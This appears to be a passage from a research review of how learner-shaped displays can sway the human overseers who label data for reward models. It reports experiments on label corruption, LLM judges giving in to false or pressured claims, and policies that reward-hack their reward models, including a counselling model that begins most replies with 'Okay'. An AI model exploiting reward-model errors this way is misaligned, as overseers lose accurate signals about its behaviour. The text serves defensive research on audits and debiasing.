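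Users of a recommender are freer to leave than paid overseers are. MovieLens users lost trust in a system that gave poor predictions, and a company that drives away its users has a strong reason to fix the problem. Paid overseers usually keep using the tool they are given, so no one learns that they are dissatisfied without asking them.

A recommender can keep a separate estimate for each user, in which case one person's distorted ratings mostly affect that person's own list. But reward models usually combine everyone's judgments into one set of scores, so if the way evidence is displayed leads most overseers into the same mistake, that mistake can affect everything the policy learns.

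New items also offer less protection in reward learning than Jiang and colleagues' theory might suggest, because a reward model's errors usually concern a whole category of behaviour. The policy produces new behaviour in every round, so overseers rarely judge exactly the same state twice. But a reward model that overrates one folded pose will overrate the next, slightly different one for the same reason.

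## Training experiments that follow distorted judgments into the reward model

Most studies of recommenders measure how a display changes people, but not what the system then learns from their changed answers. Experiments on reward models cover that step by altering the answers in a set of comparisons, training a reward model on them and measuring how far its scores move. None of these experiments uses answers swayed by a learner's own display, so they test only how altered judgments affect the reward model.

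### Swapped choices that people don't notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers notice when the record of their judgments is wrong. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. After half the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

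People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate of 87%.

The written reasons suggest that the swap fooled fewer people than the headline figure implies. In 42 cases the reason fitted the answer on the page, so the person was defending an answer they had just rejected. In another 69 it fitted the answer the person had chosen, perhaps because they remembered that answer and hadn't read the page closely. In the remaining 71 undetected cases, the reason was too vague to show which answer it referred to, such as "Good response. I like it".

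The experiment shows that asking people to look over their recorded answers is a weak safeguard. That weakness matters most for group interfaces, where ranking five clusters of 40 items creates 16,000 comparisons that the overseer never considered one by one. The experiment doesn't show that a display changed anyone's judgment, because the swap came after the choice, when a real project would already have stored the label.

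Some projects use language models as judges instead of people, so Wu ran a similar test on 15 of them. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, a message calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But several models seemed to depend on rereading their own explanations to reject it. When the conversation contained only the bare choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure worked far better, with the median model giving in 91% of the time when the message argued that the other answer was much better. An automated judge that can see the learner's opinion may therefore be very easy to sway.

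### Reward models trained on flipped labels

To see how wrong labels affect training, Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and reversed the preferred answer in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version of the data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 other pairs that kept their original labels.

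Wrong labels reduced the two measures of success by very different amounts. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, halved for DeBERTa when about 16% of labels were wrong and for Gemma when about 33% were. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, changed little at first. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, accuracy fell by 4.5 points and 20% of the pairs were ranked differently. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the effect of flipping 10% of the labels.

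The right answer can still win after its margin is halved, though. If nine people in ten prefer an answer, the Bradley–Terry model puts it 2.2 points ahead. Flipping 16% of the labels at random lowers the share to 77% and the lead to 1.2 points. Wu's results fit this account. As more labels were flipped, DeBERTa made fewer confident predictions that were right, but no more that were wrong.

Random flips still do some harm. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. The reward model apparently relied more on length, a simple feature, because it had less to learn from the labels. The direction of the robot's upper arm is also a simple feature, so careless labelling might help an early error based on it to last, even if the mistakes favour neither answer.

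Wu also tested how the damage affects choices between answers. For each of 200 prompts, a reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and a model trained on the original labels scored the pick. Picking with a reward model trained on uncorrupted labels raised that score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so its developers would have seen apparent progress. The experiment did not train a policy, and the larger reward models that companies use may tolerate more wrong labels.

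### The damage from close calls

In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model, while flipping the pairs with the largest margins left most of it. DeBERTa disagreed with the uncorrupted model on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin flips and on 23% after the large-margin flips.

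Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns much of what it knows from close calls. The training formula partly supports this, because each label moves the scores in proportion to how unexpected it is. If the reward model already gives an answer a 95% chance of winning, a label favoring that answer moves the scores with a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair it scores as even. But a flipped label on the clear pair moves the scores the wrong way with a strength of 0.95, which should also do damage. It isn't clear why those flips did so little, and the result needs repeating on other datasets and at other rates.

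If this holds, it is a problem for displays, because they probably sway people most on close calls. When blue dots became rare, people changed their answers only about colours near the middle of the range. Preference data contain many close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that labellers disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

Majority voting further concentrates the effect on close pairs. Suppose a display lowers each labeller's chance of choosing the better answer by 10 percentage points on every pair. On a clear pair, where that chance falls from 95% to 85%, a majority of five is right 97% of the time instead of almost always. On a close pair, where it falls from 55% to 45%, the majority's accuracy falls from 59% to 41%. The display therefore reverses about seven times as many majority labels on the close pair as on the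 clear one.

Common training methods treat a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. One swayed labeller can therefore reverse a label, and the reversed label counts as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues propose giving more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agree. That would reduce the effect of one swayed vote, but it would give more weight to a wrong label if the display had persuaded all the labellers.

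### Why a flipped label is only a stand-in

Wu's random flips favour neither answer, whereas a confirmation loop pushes labels towards the learner's current estimate. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that stressful working conditions shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction, a bias that more labels wouldn't average out. The paper proposes a way to test this but has no results yet. The same argument applies to a display that labellers share.

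The robot arm example shows that changing a small share of labels can mislead a reward model when the changes all favor the same behavior. Suppose 5% of all comparisons compare a folded pose with one that reaches the dot, and a display raises the share of overseers who prefer the folded pose from 10% to 60%. This changes only 2.5% of all labels. Random flips at that rate would have almost no effect, but these changes lead the reward model to rank folded poses higher.

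Whether anyone notices depends on where the test labels come from. If overseers label the test pairs on a neutral display, the reward model's accuracy falls by 4 points in this example. If they use the same misleading screen, accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, because many of the test labels contain the same mistake. Wu avoided this problem by keeping the original test labels throughout.

Wu could reliably detect even 10% corruption with a more sensitive check, which compared five reward models trained on original labels with five trained on flipped ones. Ordinary projects can't do this because they have no labels known to be clean, but a set of comparisons from a neutral display could serve as the reference.

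### Changing people's answers on purpose

The best evidence of how real people's altered answers affect a reward model comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who aimed to improve learning. In their delivery game, a van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. One path may have earned more points so far, while another reflects better driving decisions and leads towards the destination. A training method has to assume whether people are judging the points or the decisions, and it misreads their answers if it assumes wrongly.

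The researchers tried to make people follow whichever rule the method assumed. They displayed each path's points or its shortfall from the best possible play. They also taught people to apply a rule, sometimes in a different game from the one used for testing. In a separate experiment, they changed only the wording of the question. The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule.

| What the researchers changed | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
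|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on the screen | Quality of decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training in the same game | Quality of decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in a different game | Quality of decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
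| Wording of the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording of the question | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The experiment with figures had about 40 people in each condition, but the others had only nine or ten. The 10-point shift from wording came from asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The direction of such effects can be hard to control. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to favour one rule reliably moved people towards a different one.

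People trained to judge paths by the points earned so far followed that rule in three-quarters of their answers, even though they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7 on average. This is less surprising given that the on-screen question was which path had the higher score. Still, it means that an interface can change what people teach a reward model without changing what they want.

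To measure the effect on learning, the researchers trained reward functions on random portions of each set of answers and counted how often the resulting policy played nearly as well as possible. Showing people either figure raised that count at almost every amount of data, and rewording the question generally raised it too. Influencing people's answers can therefore improve learning when the displayed figure is correct. If the figures came from a learner's mistaken estimate of the reward, they would similarly pull people's answers toward the mistake. The reward model would fit those answers well, so the error could persist.

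In one exception, people trained to judge paths by the points earned so far followed that rule closely, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how few pairs compared a path that had already reached the destination with one still under way. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results. Answers that match a method's assumptions can still lead to the wrong reward if overseers see too few of the cases that matter.

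### How an exploited error exposes itself

The main reason to expect early errors to disappear is that the policy acts on them. Suppose 2% of the policy's poses are folded and overseers compare random pairs. Only about 4% of pairs contain exactly one folded pose. Because the reward model overrates folded poses, the policy learns to produce more of them. Once 60% of its poses are folded, 48% of pairs contain exactly one, and each of those pairs gives an overseer a chance to mark the folded pose down.

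The endless volleys in Pong came from training without new comparisons. Bad judgments can't explain them, because in that test Christiano and colleagues used a program that always answered according to the true reward. The policy had moved on to behaviour that the early comparisons didn't cover.

Choosing pairs by disagreement among reward models can cancel the benefit of exposure, because a mistake that all the models share may be common in the policy's behaviour but absent from the chosen pairs. Timing also matters. In the Atari games, the researchers trained the reward model on a first batch of comparisons before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy".

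They also halved the rate at which they collected comparisons each time the training time doubled. On such a schedule, if overseers supply 500 comparisons between the first and second hours, they supply another 500 between the second and fourth, and 500 more between the fourth and eighth. If an error survives the early hours, the comparisons that could correct it therefore arrive less and less often.

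### What repeated rounds correct

Wolf and colleagues more recently found evidence that repeated feedback works, at least with reliable labels. In each round, a large reward model standing in for people gave preferences on 1,000 instructions. Under heavy optimisation, policies trained after a single round scored below zero on the large model, while every method of handling preference data that they tested over four rounds kept policies above zero. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth.

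Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new reward model on the data from every round. Their early labels were as accurate as their later ones, so keeping them provided more data. If a misleading display had distorted the first round, pooling would also have preserved its mistakes, as in the averaging model, where old labels cause most of the delay in correcting an error. No experiment has yet compared training with and without the earlier rounds' labels under a display that sways people.

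Retraining can also remove particular errors without making the reward model safe to optimise against. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The counsellor's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.4. By the end of training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

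The researchers then listed the habits that the policy had exploited and built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a reply with none of them beat a reply with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy on it. The test score again rose and then fell, but the new policy's bad habits were mostly different. This is evidence against lock-in of those particular errors, although the correction came from language models that identified the habits rather than from overseers judging new samples. Pairwise accuracy was no more informative than in Wu's experiment, rising only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

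The habit of starting replies with "Okay" is also a reason to show overseers many replies at once. One such reply is harmless, so a person comparing two replies has little reason to object. Baldo and colleagues found such patterns by having a language model read 32 replies at a time. An overseer who saw many replies together might notice them too, even if the model in training had helped to arrange what was on the screen.

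### When fresh samples don't help

Showing overseers the policy's behaviour mainly corrects the reward model's overly high ratings. If the reward model underrates a good pose, the policy produces it less, and overseers lose the chance to correct the rating. The stuck runs of CLRVis may have involved errors like this, since their maps contained only the latest policy's behaviour.

Exposure also weakens if the bad behaviour takes over almost completely. When 98% of poses are folded, the share of random pairs with exactly one folded pose falls back to about 4%, and comparing two folded poses doesn't reveal that both are bad. Something similar may explain why some of Wolf and colleagues' policies never recovered when they were carried over from one round to the next. These policies' answers became less varied as training continued, even though the reward models were improving.

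Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the contrast by comparing the current policy's behaviour with a fixed reference policy's. They start from a hand-written reward and use the comparisons to learn a correction to it. In tests with simulated labels, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

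Part of that efficiency depends on accurate judgments. When the original reward and the overseer agree on a pair, the method discourages changing either item's score. When they disagree, it favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour. If a display persuaded overseers to agree with a mistaken reward, the rule for agreement would discourage correcting the mistake. The researchers weaken both rules over successive rounds, which would limit this problem but not the effect of the overseers' wrong answers.

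Grouping bad samples with good ones can hide them, but this is harder when the model exploits heavily. An overseer who opens five dots in a cluster of 40 has a 31% chance of missing every folded pose if there are eight, but a 2% chance if there are 20. The danger is greater if the map scatters the same 20 poses over ten clusters of 40, two in each. The overseer will then miss both poses in about three clusters out of four, and each miss produces a new batch of wrong comparisons.

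Overseers may not correct bad behaviour even when it is in plain view, because more samples only produce more judgments of the same quality. If 60% of samples show a folded pose, about 48 of every 100 random comparisons will set a folded pose against a different one. Overseers who judge 90% of these correctly give about 43 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If the display has lowered their accuracy to 45%, they give about 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones, and the reward model's error grows as the policy exploits it.

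## Trials of measures that could weaken the loop

A measure has to match the part of the loop it is meant to weaken. A better display, for example, doesn't help if the worst items never reach the screen. Researchers have tested several measures, mostly for other purposes, such as making labelling cheaper, search results better and medical diagnosis safer.

### Keeping a random share of items

Active learning can leave an error uncorrected when all the reward models share it, because the learner never selects the items that would reveal it. The simplest protection is to give every item some minimum chance of reaching an overseer, whatever the learner predicts. The judged items will still be an unbalanced sample, so the learner weights each one by the inverse of its probability of selection.

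Suppose the policy produces 1,000 pairs of poses. The reward models disagree about 200 of them, and overseers judge all of those. The models agree about the other 800, and overseers have a 10% chance of seeing each one. The models are wrong about 40 of those 800, and all 40 involve folded poses.

| | Pairs | Pairs judged | Errors in all pairs | Errors found | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
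| Models disagree | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Models agree | 800 | 80 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Without weights, the reward model seems to be wrong about 64 of 280 pairs (23%), and folded poses seem to cause only 4 of those errors. With weights, the error rate is the correct 10%, and folded poses cause 40% of the errors. Training on the weighted labels makes each correction of a folded pose count ten times. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the weighting can be exact because the algorithm sets the chances of selection itself and so knows how unbalanced its selection is.

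The drawback is a noisier estimate. With a 10% minimum, the number of folded-pose errors found would typically vary by about two either way, and each one moves the estimated error rate by one percentage point. There is also a 1.5% chance that none of the 40 would be found. With a 1% minimum, that chance rises to 67%, and each error found would count a hundred times.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that a weighted learner eventually finds the best model available to it if the chance of selection never falls below a fixed minimum. Their worst-case bound on the number of labels is loose. With a 10% minimum, the learner could need up to 200 times as many labels as one that doesn't choose its items. It needed far fewer in their experiments. In one set of experiments, they trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, then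 set each later item's chance of selection by the largest disagreement among the trees, with a minimum of 10%. This resembles Christiano and colleagues' method with a minimum chance of selection added. On five standard datasets, the learner requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. On four of them, its error rate was less than one percentage point from that of a learner with all the labels, and on the fifth it was three points lower.

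Weighting is less clearly useful for training neural networks, which most reward models are. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for the common case in which a learner picks items one at a time from a fixed pool and never repeats one:

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the total number of labels, and $q_m$ is the probability of picking the item that was labelled $m$th. If the learner picks at random, every weight is 1. One of the paper's suggestions is to pick at random some of the time and otherwise take the item the learner ranks highest. With 1,000 items, 100 labels and random picks 10% of the time, an item that only the random draw could have picked gets a weight between 9 and 10. The weight of a top-ranked item falls from about 0.1 at the start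 to 0.001 by the end. The weighted result therefore depends almost entirely on the ten or so random picks. The paper's other suggestion, which spreads the probability more smoothly over the items, should waste fewer labels.

In a simple regression, weighting brought the fitted line close to the one that all the labels would have given. But when Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, weighting usually made the results slightly worse. Active learning picks hard items, which makes the model look worse than it is, and they found that this bias had been partly cancelling out overfitting, which makes the model look better. They recommend the weights more firmly for measuring a finished model, where overfitting to the training labels no longer matters. Their tests measured average performance, so they don't show whether weighting would remove a particular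 early error that unweighted training had kept.

### Correcting for where an item appeared

Ranking software records where it put an item in a list but not whether anyone looked at it. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) ran an experiment to estimate the chance that people look at a result in a given position, which is called a propensity. For seven days, on a live search engine for scientific articles, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. If a result gets 100 clicks at the top but would get only 25 in tenth place, people look at tenth place about a quarter as often as the top, so a click there should count four times as much.

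They trained a ranking system on about 7,200 clicks weighted in this way and compared it with the same system trained on unweighted clicks, mixing the two systems' results and counting which ones users clicked on more. The weighted system won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102. In simulations, extra clicks hardly improved the unweighted system, because they all carried the same bias. The weighted system kept improving with more clicks, but it did worse than the unweighted one when clicks were scarce, because a few heavily weighted clicks could dominate. Capping the weights reduced this problem.

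*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a larger test. The researchers applied the standard corrections to data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, where position clearly affected clicks. The corrections reliably improved predictions of users' clicks but didn't reliably improve rankings as judged by experts. A project that tested a correction only by how well it predicted overseers' answers might miss the same failure.

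### Why weights can't repair a swayed judgment

Weighting compensates for missing judgments, but it can't correct the answers of people who looked at the item and were swayed by the display. If 60% of overseers wrongly prefer a folded pose on the learner's display, giving those comparisons a weight of ten turns 6 wrong answers and 4 right ones into 60 and 40, so the share of wrong answers stays the same.

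Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* that weighting clicks by position cannot correct for trust bias in search results. Trust bias makes people more likely to click on a poor result near the top because they trust the ranking. Suppose that people who look at a good item approve it 95% of the time wherever it appears, but approve a bad item 60% of the time in the top group and 20% of the time in a lower one. The learner would have to divide approvals in the top group by three to treat bad items equally, but leave them unchanged to treat good items equally. No single weight does both, and a compromise would rank some items wrongly.

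Their solution subtracts the false approvals before rescaling:

$$\text{corrected value} = \frac{c - \beta_k}{\alpha_k}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, $\beta_k$ is the chance that a bad item in position $k$ gets a click, and $\alpha_k$ is how much higher that chance is for a good item. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.60 and $\alpha$ is 0.35 in the top group, so the correction turns a bad item's average approval of 0.60 into 0 and a good item's 0.95 into 1. In simulations, this method beat the older corrections once it had more than a million clicks, and came close to the best possible ranking when position bias was mild. With few clicks, it did about the same as the older corrections or slightly worse.

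Overseers supply thousands of judgments rather than millions, which makes $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ harder to estimate. The correction also assumes that each position has the same effect on every bad item. That assumption would not hold if a map misled people about folded poses but not about other failures.

Even estimating the effect of position requires some variation in where items appear. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analysed a common model that adds a score for position to a score for quality and converts the sum into a click probability. If each item only ever appears in one position, shifting any amount from one score to the other leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Similarly, if folded poses always appear in the top group, no amount of data can show whether overseers favour the poses themselves or whatever appears in that group.

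Random swaps solve this without putting every item in every position. It is enough for one item to appear in both the first and second positions, another in the second and third, and so on, until shared items link all the positions. Models that score items by their features don't need swaps if similar items appear in different positions. But when a model leaves out something that affects people's choices, its estimates can be wrong even with swaps. In simulations, these errors grew as the display became less random.

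### Changing the arrangement

Shuffling keeps the learner's estimate from influencing the arrangement. Researchers have tested it in search engines, where they swap results to measure the effect of position, and many experiments shuffle items for each participant so that order effects average out. No known published trial compares shuffled and learner-made layouts for people training a reward model.

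Shuffling items loses the time that grouping them saves. The user who sorted 150 photographs with Plud took nearly three times as long without clusters. At that rate, shuffling a random 10% of items would add about a fifth to the total labelling time.

Developers could instead keep the groups but build them without the reward model, as Kompatscher and colleagues did. Nobody has compared this layout with one that includes the reward model's embedding. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think a fixed embedding can still save time. Their algorithm learns which words people consider positive, using a standard word embedding that doesn't change with people's answers. They timed people answering three kinds of question, then simulated the answers from existing human ratings.

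| Question | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one word from four and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

The learner still chose which words to display, and simulated answers can't show whether seeing four words together changes people's judgments. A fixed embedding can also group folded poses with good ones if they look alike. But that mistake wouldn't depend on the reward model's current predictions, so the display couldn't adapt to each new error in them.

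Another proposal is to show the same items to different people in different layouts and measure how much they disagree. Kern and colleagues did something similar with five fixed versions of a form, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues split their annotators between two screens. No known trial has used a layout built from a learner's own estimate.

Disagreement turns out to be a weak signal. If a share $p$ of people choose an answer on one display and a share $q$ choose it on the other, two people who saw different displays disagree more often than two who saw the same one, on average, by

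$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

A display that raises support for the folded pose from 10% to 30% therefore increases disagreement only from 30% to 34%. A 5-point shift increases it by a quarter of a point, which would be almost impossible to detect. Comparing how often each group's labels agree with the learner's prediction is much better, because shifts towards the learner then add up across items, even if the learner favours the left-hand pose in one pair and the right-hand pose in the next.

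### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Hiding the learner's predicted rewards from labellers is the easiest way to protect their judgment. When labellers need a model's help, a common compromise is to ask for their own answer before showing them the model's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of an AI tool's answers affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Some saw the tool's answers alongside the image, while the others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. The tool flagged findings at the same confidence level as when it helped radiologists label new training data, so the experiment is unusually close to a real label-suggestion loop.

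Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their answers when the AI disagreed. The extra step didn't slow them down, which surprised the researchers. Anchoring was also minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer lowers accuracy, because people also ignore good advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers from the start did slightly better overall, though they lost much of the benefit by following its mistakes. When a model will be retrained on the labels, their independence may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. A project could record people's answers before and after they see the model's, train on the first and use the second to measure how much the model influences them.

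The first answers labellers give, before they see the model's, aren't completely independent of the model either. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment on faces, people's first answers drifted towards the network's bias over time. Showing labellers the model's answers only after they finish a whole batch would delay this drift, and using new labellers for some batches would limit it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways to make people think before relying on an AI. They asked 199 crowdworkers to look at a picture of a meal, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they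 still followed some that led them to do worse than they would have alone.

People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so it may be small for a labeller who doesn't. Adding a 30-second wait to a comparison that normally takes three to five seconds would make it take seven to eleven times as long.

Fogliato and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier trials in which people decided before seeing a suggestion. One trial found marginal gains in accuracy, and another found no anchoring. The method may matter most where people would otherwise accept a suggestion without forming their own view.

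More recent work tries to help people catch a model's mistakes by showing them alternatives. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had people answer the questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could have been chance. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether people would have caught more errors if they had answered before seeing the model's suggestions.

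The model's confidence was also similar for its right and wrong answers. If that is true of a reward model, overseers who see only the items it is unsure about will miss many of its errors, which is another reason to keep a random share of items in what they see.

### Auditing labels on a neutral display

Developers who let the learner arrange the display can still check whether it is swaying overseers. They can set aside a random sample of the policy's latest behaviour and have one group of overseers judge it using the learner's display and another using a neutral one. The neutral group should be made up of new overseers, because existing ones may already have picked up the learner's bias.

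The size of the audit depends on the smallest shift towards the learner's predictions that it needs to detect. If the share of labels that agree with the learner is $p_1$ on the neutral display and $p_2$ on its own, the number of judgments needed on each display is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

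| Agreement with the learner, neutral display | Agreement, learner's display | Judgments needed on each display |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 80% | 85% | about 900 |
| 90% | 95% | about 430 |
| 80% | 82% | about 6,000 |

In the first row, the audit needs about 3,100 judgments in total. They would take about 2.5 to 4.5 hours at three to five seconds each, or about 52 hours if each one requires a minute to read two long chatbot answers.

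Using the same items on both displays reduces the number of judgments needed, because differences between items no longer add noise. If the two labels for an item differ 30% of the time, about 940 items (1,880 judgments) are enough to detect a 5-point shift. But judgments by the same person tend to resemble one another. If each person judges 50 items and the correlation between their judgments is 0.02, the audit needs about twice as many judgments.

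An average shift can also hide a serious error. In the earlier example, a display misleads most people about the 5% of pairs that compare a folded pose with a good one, but overall agreement with the learner rises by only 2.5 points. Starting from 80% agreement, an audit would need about 3,800 judgments on each display to detect that rise. Yet a sample of 1,560 pairs would contain about 78 of the affected pairs, more than enough to reveal their 50-point jump in agreement if someone examined them separately.

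The auditors usually won't know which group to examine. They could sample equally from each cluster on the learner's map and test each one, then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of being drawn to estimate the overall rate. Testing 20 clusters gives 20 chances of a false alarm, and the usual correction for this nearly doubles the number of judgments needed in each cluster.
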